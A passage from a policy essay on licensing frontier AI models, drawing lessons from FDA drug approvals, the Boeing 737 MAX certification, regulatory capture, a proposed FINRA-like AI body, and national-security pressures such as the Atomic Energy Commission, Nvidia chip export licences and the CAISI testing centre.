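Carpenter conceded that he and his colleagues had missed four or five black box warnings, but he said the FDA's own records had missed a whole bunch of them too. He released his raw data and corrected the results. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, against 5% of 226 others. (Those totals don't fit Throckmorton's "vast majority", so the two sides must have defined or dated the approvals differently.)

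In whole numbers, that is about 13 drugs compared with 11. At the lower rate, only four or five of the 88 would have had problems. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, but reclassifying a few drugs would change it considerably.

Haste isn't the only possible explanation. A drug with confusing results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline, and it may also be more likely to hurt people later. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) largely avoids this problem by looking at the calendar dates of approvals. It found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at those times had more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the link was strongest for the drugs that officials had rushed most. It is hard to see why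 riskier drugs would finish their reviews just before a holiday.

None of those dates has legal force, so officials seem to hurry to meet targets of their own. A law without a review deadline would therefore still produce some rushed approvals. The FDA's experience also shows that a deadline can increase false approvals even when missing it doesn't let the product onto the market, because officials dislike missing deadlines.

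### Faster reviews and their cost

The 1992 law let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency promised to work faster and meet deadlines. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, found that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002. It attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the law, mostly in its first five years.

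Mary Olson, an economist at Tulane University, counted the serious adverse reactions that doctors and patients reported within two years of approval for 310 new drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. She adjusted for how widely people used each drug and how novel it was. *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary of her study by the federal health research agency AHRQ, reports that a review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths. The 310 drugs had 17,797 reported deaths, or about 57 each, so 11% would be roughly six more deaths per drug. A reported death doesn't prove that the drug caused it, and the FDA may have sped up reviews most for drugs that treat the sickest people.

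According to FDAnews' *Speedy FDA Approvals Could Jeopardize Safety*, a 2014 study in *Health Affairs* found that drugs approved before the law had a 21.2% chance of eventually getting a black box warning or leaving the market for safety reasons, and that drugs approved after it had a higher chance. But several analyses from 2005 found that the share of new drugs withdrawn had barely changed. One possible explanation is that the agency had become more willing to issue warnings, which would be an improvement.

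All of this evidence concerns harm from drugs that reached the market. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) compared that harm with the benefit of getting drugs sooner. Using sales data, they estimated that faster review was worth $14 billion to $31 billion, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. They attributed every withdrawal to the law, assumed that no patient had benefited from these drugs, and estimated a loss of about 56,000 years of life.

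The law's benefits exceed its harms by less than the comparison suggests. The gains in dollars and in years imply a value of $100,000 per year of life, so the years gained are a dollar amount converted into health, and that amount includes $7 billion to $11 billion that went to drug companies. Consumers' share alone converts to between 70,000 and 200,000 years. Philipson and colleagues call their estimate of the harm an extreme upper bound, but it leaves out drugs that hurt people and stayed on sale. Those drugs would account for many of the reactions Olson counted. The law still comes out ahead on the consumers' figures, though not by much at the low end.

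This is the best evidence that a licensing authority's delays can do more harm than the mistakes it makes by hurrying. Like any study of approved drugs, it cannot count the losses that occur when companies never develop a promising drug because the trials would cost too much.

The fees also raise the worry that an agency will go easy on the companies that fund it. Fees supplied 42.5% of the budget of the FDA's drug centre in 2006, and the National Academies observed that the centre had used its new staff largely to shorten reviews rather than strengthen all its other work, such as detecting risks after approval. But after allowing for the speed of review, Olson found little connection between the fees and adverse reactions. That suggests fast reviews harmed patients more than any favouritism towards the companies paying the fees. For an AI authority, the terms attached to the funding may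 matter more than its source, and developers' fees could pay for monitoring released models as well as for quick decisions.

### The COVID-19 test of February 2020

American laboratories normally use tests of their own design without asking the FDA first. On 4 February 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the health secretary made an emergency declaration meant to speed up testing. It let the FDA authorise coronavirus tests on weaker evidence than usual, but the agency also expected laboratories to get such an authorisation before using their own tests, so they had to wait for approval.

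The same day, the FDA authorised a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. It was the first and only authorised test in the country, according to the health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General. Within days, public health laboratories checked the kit before testing patients and found that some of its chemicals failed.

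The health department's lawyers reconstructed what followed in *Summary of the Findings* (2020). The CDC learned of the problem around 8 February. Within two weeks its scientists recognised that the test would work without the contaminated chemical, which was not specific to the new virus. By the end of the month the FDA had told laboratories to go ahead without it. No patient got a wrong result from the faulty kits, because the laboratories had caught the fault first. But for weeks, while the virus was spreading, most of the country could not test for it properly.

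The CDC contaminated the kits, and the permission rule made its mistake a national problem. Suppose any new test has a 30% chance of failing in its first month. A country that relies on one test then has a 30% chance of having no working test that month. If five laboratories each use a different test and their failures are independent, that chance falls to about 0.2%. The FDA required permission when hardly anyone had it, which had the same effect as a false refusal, even though the agency had not refused anyone a better test out of excessive caution.

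The agency then relaxed its rules considerably. On 29 February it let qualified laboratories use their own tests while they prepared their applications, and in March it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without authorisation. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) reviews these changes. They made more tests available but lowered quality, and according to Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies came at a 'cost'*, many poor tests gave inaccurate results. In May the FDA again required companies to seek authorisation for antibody tests.

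Nobody knows how many infections the lost weeks caused, because supply shortages and narrow rules about who could be tested also limited testing. An AI authority could face a similar problem if criminals began using a new kind of cyberattack when the best defensive model had not yet been licensed. It could prepare by choosing a group of hospitals, banks and security teams that may use an unlicensed model in an emergency, much as the FDA eventually trusted laboratories that already met a federal standard.

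### Evidence that companies would not otherwise gather

An approval requirement also adds to what people know about a product. A company that can already sell its drug has little reason to pay for a large trial. The trial may show that the drug doesn't work, and even if it succeeds, buyers can't easily tell a careful trial from a rival's sloppy one. When approval depends on the trial, the company has to pay for it, and a regulator checks the result.

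From 1938 to 1962, American drug law required a company to show only that its drug was safe. Congress then also required proof that drugs worked, and the FDA reviewed the drugs it had allowed under the old rule. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, including some that doctors had been prescribing for decades.

A release licence could have a similar effect on frontier models. Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, claimed that its model gave novices no material help in producing a pathogen. An authority could ask for a randomised trial of that claim. Half the novices would get the model, half would get only a search engine, and both groups would attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs the same skills. If Larkspur had to register the endpoint and the number of participants beforehand, it could not keep testing until the results happened to look good, a practice that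 Henry and Ottaviani warn about with their model. Few companies would run such a trial without being asked while a competitor was preparing its own release.

### An FDA for AI

Carpenter, who had studied the FDA for years, wrote *An FDA for AI?* (2024) with Carson Ezell. Their doubts about copying the drug model mostly concern what makes drug trials informative.

Officials would have trouble defining the product they were approving. A pill sold this year is chemically the same as the pill in the trial, but a developer can retrain a model after release, rewrite its instructions or give it new tools. Outsiders can also build things from it that nobody tested, as they did with AutoGPT in 2023. Developers would put off repairs if every change needed a new approval, but if no change needed one, the original approval would soon describe a product that no longer existed. The FDA has faced this problem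 with medical devices that contain AI, and it now lets companies get advance approval for a plan of specified changes to those devices. That could work for routine updates to a frontier model, but not for a change that gives it abilities no one foresaw.

Carpenter and Ezell's second concern is that nobody can put sensible probabilities on some of the harms. Drug trials have this weakness too. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of missing it. Unlike a drug's side effect, a model failure that ordinary users would almost never meet may become common within a week of release, because people who want to misuse the model look for weaknesses and can share what they find. Testing a model on typical users would reveal very little about this danger, so testers attack models deliberately. Statisticians can calculate how many patients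 a drug trial needs, but no one yet knows how many hours of failed attacks show that a model is safe.

AI risks can also spread to people who never chose to use the product. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer may reasonably take a drug with a one in ten chance of working, because the same person bears the risk and stands to benefit. The lenient standards that Isakov and colleagues recommend for deadly diseases depend on the patient bearing both. The victims of a cyberattack get no such choice, so the argument for leniency is weaker for a model that can carry one out. Another part of their method transfers well to AI. They measure what patients lose when a regulator refuses a drug, after allowing for existing treatments, and an AI authority could likewise count only a model's advantage over the best one already on sale.

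The last difficulty is that several companies share responsibility for one AI system, whereas a drug's maker usually answers for the whole product. One firm trains the model, another runs it on its servers and a third sells an application built on it, and each may control a different safeguard.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open whether approval could work. They expect governments to learn from milder AI regulation and from better tests, and perhaps to build up to approval. *Certified Safe* designs a full scheme, but lists reliable experiments and a clear standard for when a model is ready among the unsolved problems. A scheme that started with the few dangers testers can measure, such as help with pathogens, would fit the FDA's example much better than one that required officials to certify a model as safe in general.

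An AI authority would also have trouble learning from its own record. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had 314 drugs to compare from 13 years of decisions, and about 24 of the drugs later had serious problems. An authority that decided on 20 frontier models a year would need almost 16 years to build up as many cases, and by then the early ones would involve a very different technology. It could learn faster by counting incidents for each model instead of waiting for withdrawals, and by publishing the date of every application, test and decision so that outsiders could check whether the models it approved in a hurry caused more incidents.

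## The Boeing 737 MAX and a regulator that depends on the applicant

The FDA's own staff check the data in a drug company's application, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves most of the checking to employees of the aircraft maker. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and by March 2019 two had crashed, killing 346 people. Critics often call this capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The term covers several different failures, and each needs a different remedy.

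### Delegating certification to the manufacturer

The FAA approves a new airliner's design by issuing a type certificate. The company has to show that the design meets the safety regulations, and the FAA decides whether it does. If the company modifies an older design, the FAA can amend the existing certificate. The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967.

For more than 50 years the FAA has delegated part of this work to qualified people outside the agency, many of them manufacturers' employees. Originally, each dealt directly with a contact at the FAA. A programme the FAA created in 2005 let large manufacturers appoint and manage these people themselves. Boeing had about 1,500 such "authorized representatives". They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them, and its managers stood between them and the agency's experts.

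The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of an 18-month investigation, explains that the FAA meant to delegate familiar or low-risk matters and keep new or safety-critical ones. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 62 Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf.

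Delegation on that scale would remove most of the benefit of a release licence. In the earlier example with five developers, the harmful release would go ahead with probability 0.58 without a licence and 0.09 if the authority did all its own checking. If the authority instead accepted the developer's judgement on every task it delegated, and the danger was equally likely to lie in any of the authority's tasks, the probability would be 0.25 at the FAA's 2013 level of delegation and 0.51 at its 2016 level.

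### What Boeing knew about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle at which it meets the air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally.

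Boeing badly wanted the FAA to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training. In a 2011 contract it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. No rule required anyone to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that anyone did.

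In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on the 737. They warned in their minutes that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed to the plan. According to the minutes, Boeing would use the name MCAS internally and the other description externally, but its lawyer later told the committee that the team had simply decided to keep the name.

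Boeing made MCAS more powerful in March 2016 by letting it move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Hours after managers approved the change, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to react.

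Some authorized representatives asked the right questions, but only inside Boeing. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, during which MCAS worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation. Boeing concluded that the behaviour broke no requirement and made minor adjustments. The FAA had originally planned to review the MCAS safety documents itself, but it later delegated that review to Boeing too.

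### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew switched off power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention switching off the power. The next day, with a different crew, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

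Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, when another false reading triggered MCAS four times. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

A cockpit alert should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but on more than 80% of MAX aircraft it did not work. Boeing discovered this in August 2017. An authorized representative consented to postponing the repair until 2020, and Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the problem before the Lion Air crash.

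### Which kind of capture

In their report, the committee's Democratic staff blame "regulatory capture" for the FAA's weak oversight. Their evidence supports some versions of that charge better than others.

The best-supported explanation is that the FAA depended on Boeing's data. FAA engineers could not question a simulator result they had never seen or assess a redesign they did not know about. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA commissioned, also found that the agency could not independently judge Boeing's work on MCAS. With full details, FAA engineers would probably have noticed that the software could overpower the other flight controls. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. If they are right, the regulations did not require Boeing to disclose some of the most important facts.

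The FAA's lack of expertise made this worse. The panel found that the FAA had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with limited experience. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". More experienced engineers might have asked for the missing data, and the committee blamed the FAA for asking too few questions. But even excellent engineers would have had trouble asking about a change Boeing had not mentioned.

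It is harder to show that officials wanted to keep a national champion competitive. FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. The agency also excused the MAX from having a modern crew-alerting system, partly because of the expense, although such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes. In an FAA survey, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, though only a quarter of the agency's safety staff replied. This is all good evidence that the FAA deferred to a large manufacturer. Competition with Airbus clearly drove Boeing's managers, but there is much less evidence that it drove the FAA's. The FAA's experts also did not know enough about the redesigned MCAS to warn about it, so their managers can't have overruled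 them on that.

A larger budget could remedy the lack of expertise, but it would not make Boeing disclose more or stop managers from deferring to the company.

### Changes since the crashes

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once each time they detect a problem. Pilots must also train in a simulator.

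A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which mostly addresses the FAA's dependence on manufacturers. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical design information to the FAA. The agency approves the people inside a company who act on its behalf. Those people can speak to the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with their work can face a penalty. The FAA must also check assumptions about how people will react before it delegates certain findings, which should catch another result like that of the ten-second test.

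The law did not end delegation, because the FAA could not replace 1,500 people. Better design rules also did not prevent poor manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because the aircraft had left the factory without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Nobody died, but the FAA then limited Boeing's production and sent more inspectors to its factories.

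### The same weaknesses in AI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had a budget of $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would double this, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said that people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in industry.

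The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Transformer also notes that the American centre has some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. Yet the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The centre therefore seems to lack staff and money more than ability.

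More money would not solve the problem of access. Developers decide what evaluators may see for each release and share it under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Evaluators who get only the finished model may miss what the developer learned while building it.

The authority found the hole in the cyber filters of Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, because it ran its own tests. Suppose Larkspur's staff had already found the hole, but the application form did not ask about failed tests. If the authority had delegated its testing to Larkspur's employees, the model might have gone on sale with the flaw without anyone lying. A licensing law could require developers to disclose any internal result that contradicts their safety case, and give their staff a confidential way to report one.

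Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Unlike Boeing's representatives, who were company employees acting for a public authority, these evaluators would come from outside the company. They would still need freedom to report what they found and a salary that did not depend on pleasing the company.

Pressure to protect national champions is more open in AI than it was in aviation. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) reports that after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump and several allies rejected new limits on the industry. Their stated reason was fear that China would take the lead. Officials in that administration might hesitate to refuse a leading American model, especially if testers report to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move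 to White House* says three of the centre's senior officials would soon do so.

### How AI companies influence policy

Companies can influence a regulator before it exists by shaping the law that creates it. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this happens for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which issues policymakers discuss), and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak regulation or none. The interviews show which channels the experts consider important, but not how often companies succeeded.

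*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how regulators can come to depend on industry without anyone acting in bad faith. Officials know that they don't understand the technology, so they ask people who do, and most of those people work for companies with an interest in the answer. The paper treats this as a reason for caution about regulating at all, but it could equally be a reason to pay for experts who work for the public.

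*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) gives a more concrete example: under Anthropic's draft bill, companies would pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the draft after it leaked and drew criticism.

Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, media companies and many other organised groups, any of which might lobby a central authority. Their lobbying would probably cause false refusals, such as delaying a model that gives good legal advice cheaply. The paper also says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, which weakens the barrier-to-entry objection of 2023. But they may do so more often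 once a licence is worth billions.

### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The US administration was soon considering a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

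Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. The scheme would then work much like a release licence, except that a private body would review the models. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, but Ramzanali and Lenhart cite reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told Trump a national AI regulator was a mistake.

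The plan's great attraction is that it could end the shortage of expertise, because an industry-funded body could pay salaries that Congress will not fund. Its examiners would also be more independent than Boeing's representatives, since no single applicant would employ them. However, the body's members would share an interest in lenient tests, and perhaps in tests that a newcomer would find hard to pass.

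The Council on Foreign Relations considers the design workable but sets conditions. It compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this conflict by giving public governors a majority on its board, though critics worry that those governors may acquire conflicts of their own. The council would therefore let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but allow only neutral funds to support the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean.

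The council also wants guaranteed access to models and a solution to a security problem that FINRA never had. An AI examiner's findings could be national security secrets, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. Allied governments might not trust an American body that the industry pays for.

A private body would also need a public one above it. FINRA can write rules, but the SEC must approve them, according to the law professor Andrew Tuch, quoted in Le360. Competing AI companies would probably need a statute anyway to avoid accusations of forming a cartel. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but not as a replacement for public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the advocacy group Better Markets doubts FINRA has policed brokers adequately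 even with the SEC behind it. An AI version of FINRA without such an agency above it would depend on industry as the FAA does, with no one to correct it.

### A captured regulator or none

Supporters of licensing can answer that developers already judge their own models, which is a stronger form of the same conflict of interest. Boeing's authorized representatives at least had a formal duty to the FAA, whereas an AI company's risk team has no such duty to a public authority when it decides on a release. Licensing by a partly captured regulator should therefore be compared with having no outside check.

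On that comparison, even a poor regulator may be worth having. The biased regulator in the earlier example still stopped some harmful releases, provided developers kept screening as carefully as before. Aviation gives this some support. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, with more than ten million flights a year, while manufacturers were doing much of the FAA's checking. But much of that record is due to good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, and a crash is far easier to trace to its cause than most harm from an AI model.

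The answer fails if a licence makes developers less careful. This may have happened at Boeing, which responded to worries about repeated MCAS activation by checking whether a requirement had been broken. Under a regulator, a company that would otherwise have to ask whether its product is safe may ask only whether it complies. Customers can become less careful too. Airlines trusted the certificate, and pilots trusted a manual that did not mention MCAS.

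An AI authority could measure its dependence on applicants by having a second team retest a random sample of models without seeing the developer's results or the first team's report. If the second team kept finding dangers the first had missed, the authority would know it was repeating its applicants' mistakes.

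## National-security pressure on a licensing office

Pressure on a licensing office can also come from the rest of its own government. During an international race, officials who worry about security may want the office to approve models quickly so the country stays ahead. They may also want the office to refuse a model, or keep quiet about it, so rivals can't use the model's capabilities.

The argument for approving a model is that its sales fund the next one, and that foreign customers who cannot buy an American model may buy a Chinese one. Jay Clayton, who heads the White House's AI task force, has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. The argument for refusing is that foreign spies can also buy a model that is on public sale, and that attackers may be able to use a published test result to find weaknesses.

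Which argument prevails probably depends on whether the office is licensing release or training. A release licence delays sales, but the developer can keep training its next model in the meantime, so a 90-day review does little to reduce a country's technical lead. The government may also be able to use an unreleased model itself. A security official therefore loses less from a refused release than the public does, and has more reason to worry about a licence requirement for training, which could slow research. Such an official would probably favour fast development, restricted release and secret findings. The June 2026 hold on Anthropic's models fits that pattern, but other cases fit it less clearly.

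### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme. A 1954 law let private companies build reactors and required the AEC to encourage them and to license their plants for safety. The AEC continued to make nuclear weapons while doing both. American officials also saw civilian reactors as part of the contest with the Soviet Union, so slow licensing looked like a strategic mistake.

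The weapons programme needed uranium, and for years the AEC was the only lawful buyer. Doctors had already linked radon gas in European mines to lung cancer. Merril Eisenbud, who ran the AEC's health and safety laboratory, wanted its contracts to require ventilation, but headquarters held that it had no authority over ore until the ore left the mine. The Public Health Service began studying the miners in 1950 but did not warn them of the danger, partly because it needed the mine owners' cooperation. The first federal limit on radon came in 1967. In 1990 Congress apologised to the miners and set up a compensation fund.

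The AEC also withheld findings about reactor accidents. In 1957 its Brookhaven laboratory estimated that the worst accident at a reactor might kill 3,400 people. Brookhaven updated the estimate in 1964 and 1965 for the larger plants that companies were planning, and its drafts put the number of deaths as high as 45,000. Congress was then deciding whether to extend a law that limited the industry's liability for accidents. The AEC told Congress that the damage could be substantially greater than in the 1957 study, but gave no numbers and did not release the drafts until 1973. Its officials had reason to worry, because the drafts assumed that the safety systems would fail and did not estimate how likely that was, but they could have published the figures with that caveat.

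In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water failed to reach the core of a model reactor. At hearings that opened in 1972, experts from the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) own laboratories testified that they doubted its cooling rules. The AEC division that developed new reactors also controlled the money for safety research, so the people with the most to lose from a bad result chose which tests to fund. The AEC tightened the rules at the end of 1973, which suggests that the doubts had some merit.

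The most direct evidence of this pressure is a memo from September 1972. Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser, had proposed that the AEC stop approving a type of small containment building that relies on water to absorb steam. Joseph Hendrie, another senior official, found the idea attractive but wrote that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". The AEC kept approving the design. Hendrie weighed the future of an industry against a safety question, and the AEC's mandate gave him reason to do so. He later chaired the agency that replaced the AEC.

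In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and weapons and reactor development to a separate energy research agency. It did so partly because promoting nuclear power conflicted with regulating its safety, and partly because the White House wanted an agency that would develop every kind of energy after the 1973 oil embargo.

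The AEC's approvals of commercial reactors did far less proven harm than its treatment of uranium miners. It bought the uranium they mined but declined to regulate their working conditions.

### Export licences for Nvidia's chips

The Commerce Department changed direction on chips for China several times in 20 months. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to comply with earlier American limits. Nvidia's H200 is much more powerful.

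| Date | Decision | Government's share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Commerce requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales | None |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia says officials have promised to grant licences | None announced |
| August 2025 | Commerce issues the first H20 licences | 15% |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to H200 sales to approved buyers | 25% |
| January 2026 | A new rule replaces presumed refusal of the H200 with case-by-case review | 25% |
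| December 2025 to May 2026 | Commerce approves about 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips | 25% |
| 16 November 2026 | Commerce restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres | None |

In April 2025, officials judged that the H20 could help Chinese supercomputers. By July, although the chip had not changed, they had accepted the argument that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Both are national-security arguments, so an official can cite national security as a reason either to grant a licence or to refuse it.

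Opposite pressures on a regulator add to its errors instead of cancelling out. The lone regulator in the earlier example misjudges the harmful and the good release with a probability of 0.16 each. If pressure biased it towards approval by one standard deviation half the time, and towards refusal by the same amount the other half, its decisions would look balanced on average, but the probability of each error would rise to 0.26.

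Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips from December to May, according to Goel in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*, and Commerce approved about a quarter of them. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, as Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports, but Tencent got all of its 150,000. The Pentagon had put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, note that three other buyers, including Alibaba, were not formally on the list when Commerce approved their licences.

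Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, doubted that the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The department replied that its January rule had added demanding security requirements. *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, in Korea JoongAng Daily, reports that export licensing records are normally confidential. Outsiders could question the review only because Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a special legal power to publish the records on 19 November.

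By May about ten companies had clearance to buy H200s, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. China's government did not allow sales until the summer. Nvidia then took in $2.4 billion from those sales in the three months to October, before it halted shipments. The US government's 25% share would be $600 million.

American law forbids officials to charge a fee for an export licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the legal basis for the 15% deal was doubtful from the start. Taking a share of sales also gives the licensing authority a reason to approve them. The FDA collects its fee whatever it decides about a drug, and the NRC's hourly charges, if anything, reward long reviews. But a government that takes a quarter of sales earns nothing if it refuses a licence. An AI authority with the same terms would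 make money by approving models it should refuse.

### The testing centre

Some officials have pressed the government's AI testers for more secrecy, and others have pressed for less testing. In early June 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and others told the centre then called CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the president's new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, also reports that David Sacks and other White House advisers were warning that overzealous testing by anyone could slow deployment. Companies that defended the centre included OpenAI, whose models it tests.

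The centre also kept losing directors. In April the White House asked Collin Burns to resign within days of his appointment, after it realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. According to an official cited in Bennet's (2026) *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, everyone had understood that appointment to be temporary. Fall's departure is therefore weaker evidence of interference than Burns's. The director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent institute, has run it since. In July the White House also left the centre out of Gold Eagle, its new programme for coordinating reports of software flaws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

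On 19 August, the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy. According to a letter of complaint published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the new version drops commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, and a provision for independent review of scientific methods. The letter is mostly about the census and economic statistics, but the policy covers the whole department. A letter from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) lists the centre's parent institute among the bodies the public relies on for unbiased data. Under the new version, the centre's testers have fewer rules to cite if a superior wants them to soften a result.

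The centre's staff had therefore already lost much of their independence by November, when the Associated Press reported that they had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP cited two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the office close to the White House. The White House has described its AI work as a "whole-of-government effort", and some decisions need several agencies to act together. If testers find that a model can break into power stations, the officials who must warn the power companies should hear within hours. Much of the evidence about hacking is also classified. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) relays the view that being nearer the president could bring a very small office more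 prominence and perhaps more money.

Those arguments support telling the White House quickly, but they don't justify making the arrangement informal or withholding all findings from the public. The centre could send an urgent warning to the White House and the relevant committees of Congress on the same day, and publish a summary once developers have fixed the flaw.

### The Super Intelligence Force

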